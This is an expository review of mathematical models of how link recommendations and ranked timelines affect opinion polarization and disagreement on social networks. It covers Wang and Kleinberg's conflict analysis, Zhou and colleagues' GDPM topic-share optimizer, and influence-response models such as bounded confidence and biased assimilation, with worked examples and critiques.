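If adding a tie never raises $P+D$, a platform that only suggests new ties looks harmless by that measure. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), who call $P+D$ "conflict", derived the same formula for an added tie in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* and asked how much the usual suggestions reduce conflict. The formula implies that the best tie for lowering conflict on one topic joins two people who are close in the network but far apart in opinion. When the topic is unknown and innate opinions are random, the best ties join people from different clusters who already have some indirect connection.

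One illustration has two dense clusters of 100 people, joined by two bridge groups of 10, one better connected than the other. New ties inside a cluster lowered expected conflict least. Ties between the clusters lowered it most when both people already had a contact in the better-connected bridge group. Platforms tend to suggest people who are close in the network, so some relevant suggestions also reduce conflict.

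Wang and Kleinberg measured the overlap with a score called conflict awareness, which divides the conflict an algorithm's suggestions remove by the most that any suggestions of the same total weight could remove. They hid 100 real ties from the Reddit and Twitter networks, mixed them with 100 to 1,000 pairs of users who had no tie, and had 13 algorithms distribute weight over the candidates. They assumed that users ignore irrelevant suggestions, so only the real ties could take effect.

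The algorithms' accuracy at finding real ties varied widely. A neural network that learns from the shape of the network scored as high as 0.95 on Reddit when real and false candidates were equally numerous. The Jaccard index, which rates two people by the share of their contacts they have in common, mostly scored below 0.2. Some, but not all, of the more accurate algorithms also removed more conflict. An algorithm designed only to minimise conflict was the worst at finding real ties, yet it usually had the best conflict score because the few real ties it found were very effective at reducing conflict.

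All of this holds for a network that only grows. Zhu et al. (2021), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, rely on the same property to choose which ties a platform should add. Wang and Kleinberg use "unhappiness" for the second bracket of the conservation law, which is the discomfort of disagreeing with contacts plus that of departing from one's own innate opinion. They point out that any change to the ties that lowers $P+D$ raises unhappiness by the same amount. If the model is right, a platform that reduces its users' unhappiness by editing the network will therefore raise $P+D$.

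### Suggestions by shared contacts when opinions have no anchor

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that suggesting ties based on shared contacts can polarize a model population even though nobody in it avoids people they disagree with. When some people in the model shifted their opinions towards the other group after contact and others shifted away, connecting people with few contacts in common moderated opinions.

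Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, built a model that contains the shared-contacts rule as a special case. In each step every user gains one new contact and drops an existing one at random, because attention is limited. The chance that user $i$ gets $j$ as the new contact is

$$\rho H_{ij} + (1-\rho) S_{ij}$$

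$S_{ij}$ grows with the number of contacts $i$ and $j$ share, raised to a power $\eta$. Doubling the number of shared contacts roughly doubles the chance at $\eta = 1$ and roughly quadruples it at $\eta = 2$. $H_{ij}$ grows as their opinions get closer, with $\beta$ as the exponent. The parameter $\rho$ runs from 0, where only shared contacts count, to 1, where only opinions do.

Opinions then change by

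$$x_i \leftarrow 0.99\,x_i + 0.1 \times \text{average over contacts of } \tanh(0.3\,x_j)$$

The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so a contact with an extreme opinion has only slightly more influence than one with a fairly strong opinion. People have no innate opinions in this model, so someone with no influences slowly drifts back to neutral. Someone surrounded by strong views moves in the same direction, up to a limit of 10 either way. On a network that stays connected, everyone ends up agreeing at one extreme, about 9.95 or −9.95.

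When Dantas Franco and colleagues set $\eta$ equal to $\beta$ and raised both, polarization appeared at every value of $\rho$ once the preference was strong enough. With a preference for similar opinions, this happened at a power of about 1, and the network split into two camps of similar size with no ties between them. With a preference for shared contacts, it took a power well above 1, and the network usually split into one large majority and many small groups cut off from it.

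When the preference for similar opinions was strong and the preference for shared contacts was weak ($\eta$ below 1), a mixture with $\rho$ between about 0.5 and 0.75 led to two camps with less extreme opinions than at any other setting. A modest share of friend-of-friend suggestions kept these camps connected. At lower values of $\rho$, one side took over the whole population, and at higher values the camps drew apart and became more extreme.

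*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares two reconnection rules in a voter model, where each person holds one of a few discrete opinions and adopts them from contacts. People could reconnect either to anyone who shared their opinion or only to friends of friends. The friend-of-friend rule broke the network into many small pieces, much as the shared-contacts rule did for Dantas Franco and colleagues. But it also led to higher final polarization than reconnecting to anyone like-minded, whereas Dantas Franco and colleagues found the opposite ranking.

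### Whether people separate or polarize first

In these models, contact and opinion change together, so you can't tell from the end state alone which changed first. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) examines the order of events in a simulated network of 500 users, who each start by following 15 others. Users see posts from the accounts they follow, plus ten recommended posts. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and users are influenced only by posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, an assumption known as bounded confidence. With some probability, a user unfollows one account that posted something outside that range and instead follows the account that wrote a recommended post they agree with. Users may also repost something they agree with.

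Zhao and colleagues compared recommending posts close to the user's opinion with recommending posts from accounts that share many contacts with the user. They plotted segregation (the share of follow ties between people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other, rescaled so that a random network scores zero) against polarization, and used the area under the curve to measure which came first. A large area means that most of the polarization happened after the network had segregated.

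The speed of opinion change had the most effect on whether opinions split or users segregated first. Opinions split before many people had unfollowed anyone when users moved quickly towards the posts they saw, but unfollowing came first when they moved slowly. When opinion change and unfollowing happened at similar speeds, recommending posts by opinion made segregation more likely to come first. In some runs where influence was much faster than unfollowing, these recommendations made the opinion split more likely to come first.

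Almost all of the segregation-first runs ended in consensus without reposting, but many ended in separate camps with it. The segregation measure is also at its maximum when everybody agrees, so a high value need not mean separate camps. In these runs, reposting also raised the number of unfollowings by 34%, because an account that a user agrees with can pass on a post that the user rejects. Recommending by opinion made unfollowings happen 32% earlier. To a researcher who measures only polarization, such a network would look healthy while its users were sorting themselves.

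### Why the models disagree

| Model | Opinions | Which ties go | Which ties come | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chitra and Musco | Anchored to innate opinions | Weight leaves disagreeing pairs | Weight goes to agreeing pairs | Polarization rises steeply |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Anchored | Random, or by disagreement | Random, or friends of friends | Steep rise only with both rules |
| Wang and Kleinberg | Anchored | None | Suggested ties | $P+D$ never rises |
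| Dantas Franco and colleagues | No anchor | Random | By shared contacts or similar opinion | Polarization above a threshold |
| Zhao and colleagues | No anchor, distant opinions ignored | Accounts with disagreeable posts | Authors of agreeable posts | Consensus or camps |

The reassuring result of Wang and Kleinberg depends on new ties taking no attention away from existing ones. In the other models people have a fixed amount of attention, so a new contact displaces an old one, and the swap can raise $P+D$ even though the addition alone would lower it. Fixed attention seems more realistic for a feed, since a post that moves up pushes another one down.

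Friend-of-friend suggestions polarize the population in Dantas Franco and colleagues' model but leave it unchanged in Bhalla and colleagues' model, mostly because only the second anchors people to fixed innate opinions. What triggers the deletion of ties can't explain the difference, since both models delete ties at random, at least in the runs where Bhalla and colleagues isolate these suggestions. Suppose the network breaks into pieces for reasons unrelated to opinion. If innate opinions are fixed and random, 100 people in any piece will have an average opinion within about 0.06 of zero, so no camps form unless something sorts people by opinion, as deleting ties between people who disagree does. Without anchors, each piece drifts to an extreme of its own, and two pieces are as likely to reach opposite extremes as the same one. Dantas Franco and colleagues also needed a strong preference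 for people with many shared contacts to get polarization, while Bhalla and colleagues picked among friends of friends at random.

In other models, it matters why people drop ties. When people drop ties to those they disagree with and random strangers replace them, as in one of Bhalla and colleagues' controls, polarization barely changes. Zhao and colleagues' users also drop accounts for disagreeable posts, but they replace them only with authors they agree with, and they ignore opinions far from their own. These populations could split even when the recommended posts were random.

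It is unclear which assumptions describe real users. People probably have some deeply rooted views and pick up others from whoever is talking, and the anchored models suit the first kind better. There is little direct evidence on suggested ties. Zhao and colleagues cite one study of Twitter in which accounts that followed the platform's "Who To Follow" suggestions ended up in denser but more politically diverse networks than accounts that followed people through social endorsement. *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds no consistent relationship between these systems and polarization, and notes that more of the evidence concerns what people are exposed to than whether their attitudes change.

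### Edits that no ranker makes

Zhou and colleagues object that neither reweighting the whole network nor adding a few ties matches what a timeline algorithm does, and this applies to every model in the table to some degree. Chitra and Musco's administrator needs to know everyone's opinion and optimises the entire network at once. X's ranker scores one post for one viewer without using opinions. It may well favour agreeable posts, because people like them, but it may also favour posts that provoke an angry reply. No platform has minimising disagreement as a goal in its code, so the assumption that it does so is a guess about the effect of ranking for engagement.

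The administrator's tie weights can fairly be read as a summary of exposure. If the feed shows Ana more of Ben's posts, Ben's weight in Ana's opinion goes up, whatever the software was computing, and a fixed total weight per user resembles a feed with a fixed number of places. But the weights in these models run both ways, while a feed can show Ana all of Ben's posts and show Ben none of hers. The conservation law and the ceiling on polarization both fail once influence is one-sided. The 40-fold and 700-fold figures also can't serve as estimates of what a ranker does, because they come from an editor that can strengthen any pair in the network by any amount within its cap.

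Adding and deleting ties is even further from ranking, because users decide whom to follow and link suggestions are a separate feature of the platform. X's feed can fill up with posts from strangers without any ties changing. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* gives a reason to treat the two separately. In its economic model, curation increases polarization on a fixed network, but the effect is less clear when curation also influences how many people users follow and how good the content is. Zhao and colleagues' model comes closest to a feed, because recommended posts influence users who don't follow the author. But one version of its recommender recommends posts expressing opinions closest to the user's, the other uses shared contacts, and neither predicts what the user will do with a post.

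A tie also has a single weight for every topic. Suppose Ana follows Ben, and the feed shows her his posts about football but never his posts about taxes. He then has a lot of influence on her views about football and none on her views about taxes, so any single value of $w_{ij}$ is wrong for at least one topic.

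## How ranked timelines become a network of influence

Zhou and colleagues keep the follow ties unchanged and calculate a second set of ties from what the feed shows people. They work with topics rather than single posts. A platform can count how much of each user's feed belongs to each topic and whose posts it shows on that topic, then use these counts to estimate how much of one user's feed comes from another.

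### From topic shares to ties

The model needs two matrices for $n$ users and $k$ topics. In the user-topic matrix $X$, the entry $X_{it}$ is the fraction of user $i$'s feed that belongs to topic $t$. In the influence-topic matrix $Y$, the entry $Y_{tj}$ is the fraction of the recommended posts on topic $t$ that come from user $j$. Each row of both matrices sums to 1.

Suppose Ana's feed is 70% football and 30% taxes, and Ben writes 10% of the recommended football posts and 40% of the recommended tax posts. Ben's share of Ana's feed is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 19%. Computing this sum for every pair of users is a matrix multiplication, so the entry of $XY$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $j$'s share of $i$'s feed.

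These shares need not match in the two directions, since Ben may never see a post of Ana's. The formulas for $P$ and $D$ at equilibrium assume ties that run both ways, so Zhou and colleagues add the transpose, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped. They interpret it as the influence of an audience on an author, because people want to write things that their readers like. The matrix of added ties is

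$$A_X = \frac{CW}{2n}\left(XY + Y^\top X^\top\right)$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of the original ties and $C$ sets how much weight the feed adds. People then average over both sets of ties, and their opinions settle at $z = (I+L+L_X)^{-1}s$, where $L_X$ is the Laplacian of the added ties.

In the larger of the two networks that Zhou and colleagues collected, the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.5 if $C = 0.1$ and every follow has weight 1. If Ben sees none of Ana's posts, the feed adds a tie of weight 0.09 between them, about a tenth as strong as a follow.

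Zhou and colleagues describe $C$ as the fraction by which the feed increases total tie weight, and suggest 10% or 50% as realistic values. Taken literally, their formula adds half as much, because the entries of $A_X$ sum to $CW$ while those of the original matrix, which lists each tie once for each end, sum to $2W$. However, they report that most users' total weight rises by roughly the fraction $C$, so their code may count $W$ in both directions. In either case, $C$ is a guess about how strongly people respond to recommended posts compared with the accounts they follow, and no data in the paper determine its value.

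### Two camps with a feed

The two-camp network shows what the added ties do. Its four users have innate opinions 1, 1, −1 and −1. The tie inside each camp has weight 1, and each user has one tie of weight 0.25 to someone in the other camp, so $W = 2.5$. With $C = 0.4$, the factor $CW/2n$ is 1/8. Each camp writes all the posts on one of the two topics, and its two members contribute equally.

Suppose everyone's feed is 90% their own camp's topic and 10% the other's. The two members of the opposite camp then each supply 5% of a user's feed, so the feed adds a tie of (0.05 + 0.05)/8 = 0.0125 between any two people from different camps. Everyone has two such ties, which raises their contact $c$ with the other camp from 0.25 to 0.275. The earlier formulas for two camps then apply with $c = 0.275$.

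| Feed (own camp's topic / other camp's) | Contact $c$ | Expressed opinions | $P$ | $D$ | $P+D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 0.25 | ±0.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 100/0 | 0.25 | ±0.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 90/10 | 0.275 | ±0.65 | 1.66 | 0.92 | 2.58 |
| 50/50 | 0.375 | ±0.57 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 2.29 |

A balanced feed lowers the index most, as expected. More surprisingly, a feed with 90% of its posts from the user's own side, which critics would call an echo chamber, also brings the camps closer together, and a feed with no posts from the other side leaves the index unchanged.

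### Computing opinions without listing the ties

On a real network, there are too many added ties to write down. The larger network has 27,058 users and 268,860 follow ties, but about a third of the entries of $A_X$ are nonzero, which adds roughly 120 million ties.

The calculation is still feasible because all this influence passes through a small number of topics. Ana's feed affects her only through the average opinion of each topic's authors. If she reads about football and taxes, the feed's effect on her depends on two averages, however many people write the posts. Ben, as an author, is similarly influenced by one total per topic, the sum of its readers' opinions weighted by how much of the topic each one reads. So the feed's effect on the population depends on $2k$ numbers, two for each of the $k$ topics.

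If we knew these $2k$ numbers, we could use fast solvers to find everyone's opinions from the original ties alone. Those opinions must reproduce the same $2k$ numbers, which gives $2k$ equations for $2k$ unknowns. With 100 topics, the matrix to invert has 200 rows instead of 27,058.

The Woodbury identity, a standard result in linear algebra, puts these steps into one formula. Let $U$ be the matrix with $X$ and $Y^\top$ side by side, and $V$ the matrix with $Y$ on top of $X^\top$, so that $UV$ is the bracket in the definition of $A_X$. Let $M$ be $I + L$ with each person's total added weight on the diagonal, and let $\alpha = CW/2n$. Then

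$$z = M^{-1}s + \alpha M^{-1}U\,(I - \alpha V M^{-1}U)^{-1}\,V M^{-1}s$$

The first term is what people would express if every post in the feed expressed the neutral opinion 0, and the second term corrects for the opinions the posts actually express. The "low-rank updates" in the paper's title are matrices like $A_X$ that are built from a few topics and therefore take little memory to store and little computation to use.

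For a network of 56,739 users, the shortcut took about 15 seconds and direct inversion almost four hours. The opinions it computed differed from the exact ones by less than a billionth. Zhou and colleagues ran the shortcut on networks of up to 2.5 million users, where it took about eleven minutes.

### Choosing a different mix of topics

Zhou and colleagues then ask how a platform should change its users' feeds to minimize $P + D$. The platform may change $X$, the mix of topics each person sees, but not $Y$. It can show Ana more about taxes, for example, but cannot choose whose tax posts she gets. Each user's shares must add to 1, and no share may move by more than $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.1$, a topic that makes up 30% of someone's feed can end up between 20% and 40%.

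Their algorithm, GDPM (gradient descent-based polarization minimization), starts from the current feeds and computes everyone's opinions with the shortcut. It calculates how a small change in each share would affect the index, moves all the shares in the direction that lowers it, and corrects any that break the limits. It repeats these steps until the index stops falling. Because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck at a set of feeds that is better only than similar ones, so GDPM approaches the best set that the limits allow.

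The response to a small change in one share has a simple form once we rearrange the formula that Zhou and colleagues give:

$$\frac{\partial (P+D)}{\partial X_{it}} = -\frac{CW}{2n}\sum_j Y_{tj}\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

The sum is the average squared gap between the user's opinion and the opinions of the topic's authors. GDPM therefore shifts each user's feed towards topics whose authors disagree with that user. Musco and colleagues found the same rule for single ties, and here it is averaged over everyone who writes on the topic.

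In the two-camp network with 90/10 feeds, a user's gap to authors who post on their own topic is 0, and the squared gap to other authors is 1.66. With $\theta = 0.1$, GDPM would move everyone to 80/20 feeds, which would lower the index from 2.58 to 2.50.

The limit applies to each topic separately, so the platform may change feeds most for users with the broadest interests. It can replace at most a tenth of the feed of someone who reads about only one topic. If someone reads about ten topics equally, it can replace the whole feed, because each topic's share can fall from 10% to 0 while ten new topics rise from 0 to 10% each.

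GDPM recomputes opinions in every round, so speed matters more than it would for a single calculation. On the larger network, one round took 7.7 seconds with the shortcut and 25 minutes without it. A general-purpose convex solver ran out of memory on networks of more than 500 users, even with 102 gigabytes available.

### Where the opinions and the feeds came from

To test GDPM, Zhou and colleagues drew two samples, of 5,000 and 50,000 accounts, from an older list of X accounts that were active in US political discussions. Only 30% to 50% of the accounts were still active and public in March 2022. The researchers collected each remaining account's followers and up to 3,200 of its recent tweets, connected accounts where one followed the other, and kept the largest connected piece of each network. The resulting networks are X-Small, with 1,011 users and 1,960 ties, and X-Large, with 27,058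 users.

Zhou and colleagues call the opinions in these datasets "ground truth", but they are estimates. A method by the political scientist Pablo Barberá places each account on a left-right scale according to which known political accounts it follows. Zhou and colleagues centred these scores, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and used them as innate opinions. But people choose whom to follow after years on a platform, so the scores may already contain the influence that the model is supposed to add. Most accounts in both samples are near one end of the scale or the other, as expected, since the original list consisted of people who argue about politics.

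The feeds are estimates too, since outside researchers cannot see what a platform shows each user. Zhou and colleagues sorted hashtags into 100 topics according to which accounts used them, and assumed that each user's feed had the same mix of topics as the user's own tweets. For $Y$ they used each account's share of the retweets on a topic. If a ranking algorithm shows people a different mix from what they post, as it might when angry replies raise a post's score, these estimates would not include the difference.

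### What the optimizer changed

The table gives the index after optimization as a percentage of its value with the original feeds, for $C = \theta = 0.1$. The other two columns give results for simpler strategies that Zhou and colleagues designed for comparison. One moves each feed towards topics whose authors are, on average, close to the population's mean opinion. The other moves each feed towards topics whose authors lean the opposite way from the reader.

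| Network | GDPM | Towards opposing topics | Towards uncontroversial topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Small | 96.24% | 96.88% | 99.70% |
| X-Large | 93.44% | 94.37% | 99.74% |
| 21 networks with synthetic opinions and feeds | 85.62% to 94.34% | 88.28% to 95.59% | 100% |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, GDPM lowered polarization and disagreement by 3.8% on X-Small and by 5.6% to 14.4% on the other datasets. They write that the reduction was at least 5.6% across all datasets, but that is true only if X-Small is excluded.

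The effects are modest compared with those in models where the platform can edit ties directly. Musco and colleagues let a platform redistribute all the tie weight in a Reddit network and reported a reduction of about 60,000-fold. A platform has much less power if it can only adjust the mix of topics, within limits, and can't change follow ties.

Zhou and colleagues' introduction gives the example of showing a user less of a highly polarizing topic and a little more of a less controversial one. Doing this for every user cut the index by only 0.3% on the two X networks and not at all on the others. GDPM did the opposite on X-Large, giving more weight to topics whose authors lean strongly to one side and less to topics whose authors' average opinion is near the middle. The topics that gained most were political, although GDPM had no information about the topics' content.

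The formula for the response to a share explains this. The sum of the squared differences between each user's opinion and the average opinion of a topic's authors is smallest for a topic in the middle of the opinion range and grows as the topic moves towards either end. A topic with one-sided authors is therefore a good way to connect people with opinions unlike their own. After watching GDPM work, Zhou and colleagues designed a comparison strategy based on opposing topics, which achieved most of the same reduction.

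Here, a topic is "controversial" if its authors lean one way on average. If half the authors are at −1 and half at 1, the average is zero and the topic would count as uncontroversial, even though every reader would find someone to disagree with.

When Zhou and colleagues held the shares of political topics fixed on X-Large, the index fell only to 97.69%, about a third of the full reduction. It fell at all because the model gives each person a single opinion, so a reader moves towards the writer's political position whatever the post is about. If people who post about gardening lean left, a conservative who reads more about gardening becomes more moderate on politics. In the model, topics affect how much of Ben's writing reaches Ana, but not which of her views it changes.

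The optimizer's results on the synthetic networks depended on how Zhou and colleagues chose each topic's authors. They first chose them at random, which gave every topic an average opinion near zero, and the optimizer could hardly reduce the index. They got the results in the table only after giving topics authors from one part of the opinion range, as in the real data, where the average innate opinion of a topic's authors ranges from −0.65 to 0.65.

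The averages of the expressed opinions were much closer together even before optimization, between −0.066 and 0.118, and GDPM narrowed them to between −0.028 and 0.076. Ordinary averaging had already removed most of the spread between topics, because the average user of X-Large has about 20 ties and their innate opinion counts for roughly 5% of what they express. The optimizer worked on the small differences that remained.

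### Why the feed can never raise the index

In the two-camp network, every feed did at least as well as having no feed. The same is true of every network in the model because of the conservation law. Under this law, $P + D$ and the discomfort of disagreeing with contacts or departing from one's innate opinion add up to a constant, and averaging makes the discomfort as low as the network permits.

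Adding the feed's ties cannot reduce the discomfort of any set of opinions, because each tie contributes its weight times a squared gap, and neither can be negative. The lowest possible discomfort therefore cannot fall either. Since the sum is fixed, $P + D$ cannot rise. It stays the same only if all the new ties join people who already express the same opinion, as with the 100/0 feeds.

The argument holds for any $X$, $Y$ and $C$. The model can therefore rank feeds against each other, which is all GDPM requires, but it always rates a feed as better than no feed. Zhou and colleagues present it as the first model that can quantify how timeline algorithms affect polarization and disagreement. With the index they chose, it cannot show a harmful effect, whatever the data.

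Polarization alone has no such guarantee. Suppose Ana has innate opinion 1 and a tie of weight 1 to Cal, who is at −1, while Ben is at 0.2 and has no ties. Ana and Cal settle at 0.33 and −0.33. If the feed adds a tie of weight 1 between Ana and Ben, they settle at 0.30 and 0.25. Ana's lower opinion pulls Cal up less, so Cal slips to −0.35, and Ben has moved away from the average. $P$ rises from 0.249 to 0.262, but $D$ falls from 0.444 to 0.425, so the combined index still falls. Zhou and colleagues report their results for this index, and a lower value does not by itself mean that the population is less polarized.

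The guarantee comes from two choices in the construction of $A_X$. One is that the feed only adds influence, as if attention were unlimited. We can model fixed attention by scaling down all the ties in the two-camp network after adding the feed, so that each user's total weight stays at its original 1.25. The index still falls with 50/50 feeds, from 2.67 to 2.46, but it rises to 2.74 with 90/10 feeds and to 2.82 with 100/0 feeds. The turning point is 80/20, because a fifth of each user's original tie weight went to the other camp. Under fixed attention, a feed raises the index when it is more one-sided than the network it displaces, which is close to what the critics claim.

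The other choice is the transpose, which makes readers influence authors as much as authors influence readers. In the earlier example of two commentators at 1 and −1, each with 50 neutral followers, one-way influence raised $P$ from 2 to 27. If every follower also influences the commentator with weight 1, the commentators end up at 0.04 and −0.04, and $P$ falls to 0.04. The followers read the same posts in both cases. Some authors do adapt to their audience, but each reader is unlikely to influence an author with thousands of followers as much as the author influences the reader.

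Two-way ties also keep the mean opinion fixed in this model, so even a platform that promoted one party's authors to everyone would not shift the population's average to the left or right. It would change how far apart people's opinions are.

### What the topic shares leave out

In the model, every reader of a topic sees the same authors in the same proportions. If left-wing and right-wing users both read about taxes, $XY$ cannot describe a feed that shows each group only its own side's tax posts. A researcher could split the topic into "taxes, left" and "taxes, right", as the two-camp example effectively does, and some of the 100 hashtag topics may be partisan enough to work this way. But a ranker like X's selects individual posts, and much of its personalization could happen within a topic, which the model does not represent.

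The shares also don't account for position, so a post at the top of Ana's feed counts as much as one she never scrolls down to. This is easier to fix, since a platform could weight each post by the time people spend on it before computing $X$.

The model also holds the shares in $X$ fixed while opinions move, so Ana's feed stays the same if she loses interest in taxes or starts to click on angrier posts. Her innate opinion stays fixed too, however long the feed runs.

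The advice to promote controversial topics rests on the assumption that people's opinions always move towards what they read, and move more when it differs more from their own view. If some readers instead move away from opposing views, the same feeds could increase polarization. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing other models of opinion change and comparing their own findings about topics with results from political science.

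### Models that followed

Zhou and colleagues also listed directed ties, faster algorithms and more realistic models of current feeds as future work. Later papers have taken up all three, but they describe the platform in their own ways instead of using the matrices $X$ and $Y$.

Sun and colleagues have methods for lowering $P + D$ whose running time grows more slowly than the network. GDPM requires the platform to know everyone's innate opinions. Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues drop that assumption in *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* and have the platform learn from repeated interventions.

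Two models track each person's opinion on each topic separately, so posts about gardening need not change anyone's view of taxes. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), the recommender chooses a stance for each user and topic. It pulls the user towards that stance in proportion to the gap between the stance and the user's opinion, so a recommendation that matches that opinion has no effect. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) places a recommender on a network with one-way ties, where an account can influence its followers without responding to them.

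One-way influence is also central to the model that Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), in *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, built on the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Aristides Gionis was also an author of the 2024 paper. Here each user $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of reading their feed in a given round and a probability $p_i$ of posting. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$ when both are active, the average influence of $j$ on $i$ is

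$$q_i\,p_j\,W_{ij}$$

Any weight left unused in a round returns to the user's own previous opinion, so total attention is fixed and another person's posts take weight only from that opinion. Because different people are active in each round, opinions keep fluctuating around stable averages, and these fluctuations add to the expected polarization and disagreement.

In a simulation with 100 users, the average opinion depended on how much users read and posted, an effect that Zhou and colleagues' two-way ties exclude. Half the users had innate opinion 0 and read and posted half the time. The other half had innate opinion 1. When this second group read a lot but rarely posted, the average opinion of the whole population was about 0.48. When it posted a lot but rarely read, the average was about 0.53.

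The index can also get worse in this model. Theologis and colleagues tested a plausible rule on a network from the review site Epinions. The rule turned influential extremists into silent readers and influential moderates into broadcasters who post constantly and never read. It worked when opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1. But when the researchers split the network into two camps, with opinions below 0.3 in one and above 0.7 in the other, there were no real moderates to promote. The least extreme members of each camp became broadcasters and stopped reading the other side's posts. Disagreement fell, but polarization rose by more, so their sum increased.

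Theologis and colleagues treat a change in $p_j$ as the platform amplifying or throttling author $j$. Each author has a single posting probability for all readers, so this approach is coarser than the topic shares in one respect. It cannot describe a feed that shows Ben's posts to Ana but hides them from Cal.

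## How people's responses to content set the direction of the effect

Zhou and colleagues advise showing people more posts from authors who disagree with them. Whether this works depends on whether readers move towards the views in those posts, ignore them or move further away from them.

An influence-response function states how far, and in which direction, an opinion moves after exposure to another opinion at a given distance. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, use one that covers several theories at once. Opinions run from 0 to 1. When person $i$ reads a post by person $j$, whose opinion is at distance $d$, $i$'s opinion changes by

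$$\alpha\,(1-\gamma d)\,(o_j-o_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the persuasiveness of the post and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its pull weakens with distance. The plot of movement against distance is a straight rising line when $\gamma = 0$, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. A positive $\gamma$ bends the line into an arch. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the arch crosses zero at a distance of $1/\gamma$, and readers beyond that distance move away from the post.

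Suppose Ana's opinion is at 0.2, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$. A post at 0.4 moves her to 0.26, a post at 0.7 leaves her where she is, and a post at 0.9 pushes her to 0.06.

### Assimilation and bounded confidence

Assimilation means moving towards an opinion one has been shown. Personalization here means a feed that shields users from opinions unlike their own. If people respond only by assimilating and ties run both ways, personalization can keep camps from merging but cannot push them apart, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) proved in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that a round of averaging on a network with two-way ties never raises disagreement $D$, however strongly people's ties favour others like themselves.

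In bounded-confidence models, readers ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a threshold, as Zhao and colleagues' simulated users did. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues (2000) had random pairs of people meet and move their opinions closer together if they were already near enough. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause (2002), each person adopts the average of all the opinions within the threshold at once.

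Suppose four people hold opinions 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule. With a threshold of 0.25, the first two move to 0.2, the other two move to 0.7, and nobody moves again. $P$ falls slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25, but the gap between the two middle opinions grows from 0.3 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.35, the two people in the middle influence each other, and after four rounds all four agree on 0.45.

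For such readers, a feed that hides only the posts they would have ignored makes no difference, but a narrower feed does. If the four people would listen to anyone within 0.35 but the feed shows them only opinions within 0.25, they end up in the same two groups as people with the lower threshold. Widening the feed past 0.35 would have no effect on their opinions, and if the feed has a fixed number of places, it would waste some of them on posts these people ignore.

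### Biased assimilation

Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view readily and to scrutinise evidence against it. In a well-known experiment from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed people on both sides of an issue the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more convinced. Dandekar and colleagues built this into averaging. They read an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 as a person's degree of support for one side, and update it as

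$$x \leftarrow \frac{w x + x^b s}{w + x^b s + (1-x)^b (1-s)}$$

where $s$ is the average opinion the person encounters, $w$ is the weight on their own opinion and $b$ is the strength of the bias. With $b = 0$ this is ordinary averaging.

Suppose two people with opinions of 0.6 and 0.4 read balanced material ($s = 0.5$), with $w = 1$. Without bias, their opinions move to 0.55 and 0.45. With $b = 2$, they move to 0.62 and 0.38, and approach 1 and 0 if the two keep reading. Biased readers respond to everything they see, unlike readers with bounded confidence, but they give less weight to the part that contradicts their opinion.

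Dandekar and colleagues then placed biased people in two equal groups, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Each person is $h$ times as likely to have a tie to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. The outcome depends on $b$ and $h$:

- If $b$ is at least 1, the groups end at 1 and 0, however small the preference for one's own group.
- If $b$ is below 1 but at least $2/(h+1)$, the groups settle at two different opinions short of the extremes.
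- If $b$ is below $2/(h+1)$, everyone ends at 0.5.

When bias is mild, the network therefore determines whether the groups split. With $b = 0.3$, the groups agree if five of every six contacts are in a person's own group. If six of every seven are, their opinions settle at about 0.67 and 0.33, and if nine of every ten are, at about 0.89 and 0.11. When bias is strong, more mixing between the groups cannot prevent the split. *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* similarly reports, using a different model, that confirmation bias alone polarized simulated learners and that filter bubbles made the process faster and more intense.

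The ranking method also affects the direction. Dandekar and colleagues analysed three simple algorithms that recommend red or blue books according to what similar readers own. Suppose a reader's books are 60% red, in a population whose shares of red books are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An algorithm that recommends the most relevant book always picks a red one, which polarizes even an unbiased reader. An algorithm that follows a random chain from the reader's books to other owners and on to their books recommends red only 53% of the time, which moderates an unbiased reader. But if the reader accepts red books with probability 0.6 and blue ones with probability 0.4, red books make up 63% of those accepted, and the reader drifts towards red. A feed that sorts posts by score and shows the top ones is closer to the first algorithm.

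### Reinforcement and repulsion

Like-minded people can also push each other toward more extreme views. According to persuasive-argument theory, from social psychology, people exchange reasons as well as positions. Suppose Ana and Ben each know three arguments for a new tax and one against. Averaging their opinions would change nothing, since they agree. But if Ben posts an argument for the tax that Ana hadn't heard, she knows four for and one against, and the share of her arguments that favour the tax rises from 75% to 80%. An opponent's post with a new argument against the tax would have lowered it. If people respond this way, personalization polarizes them, because it shows each side its own arguments and withholds the other side's.

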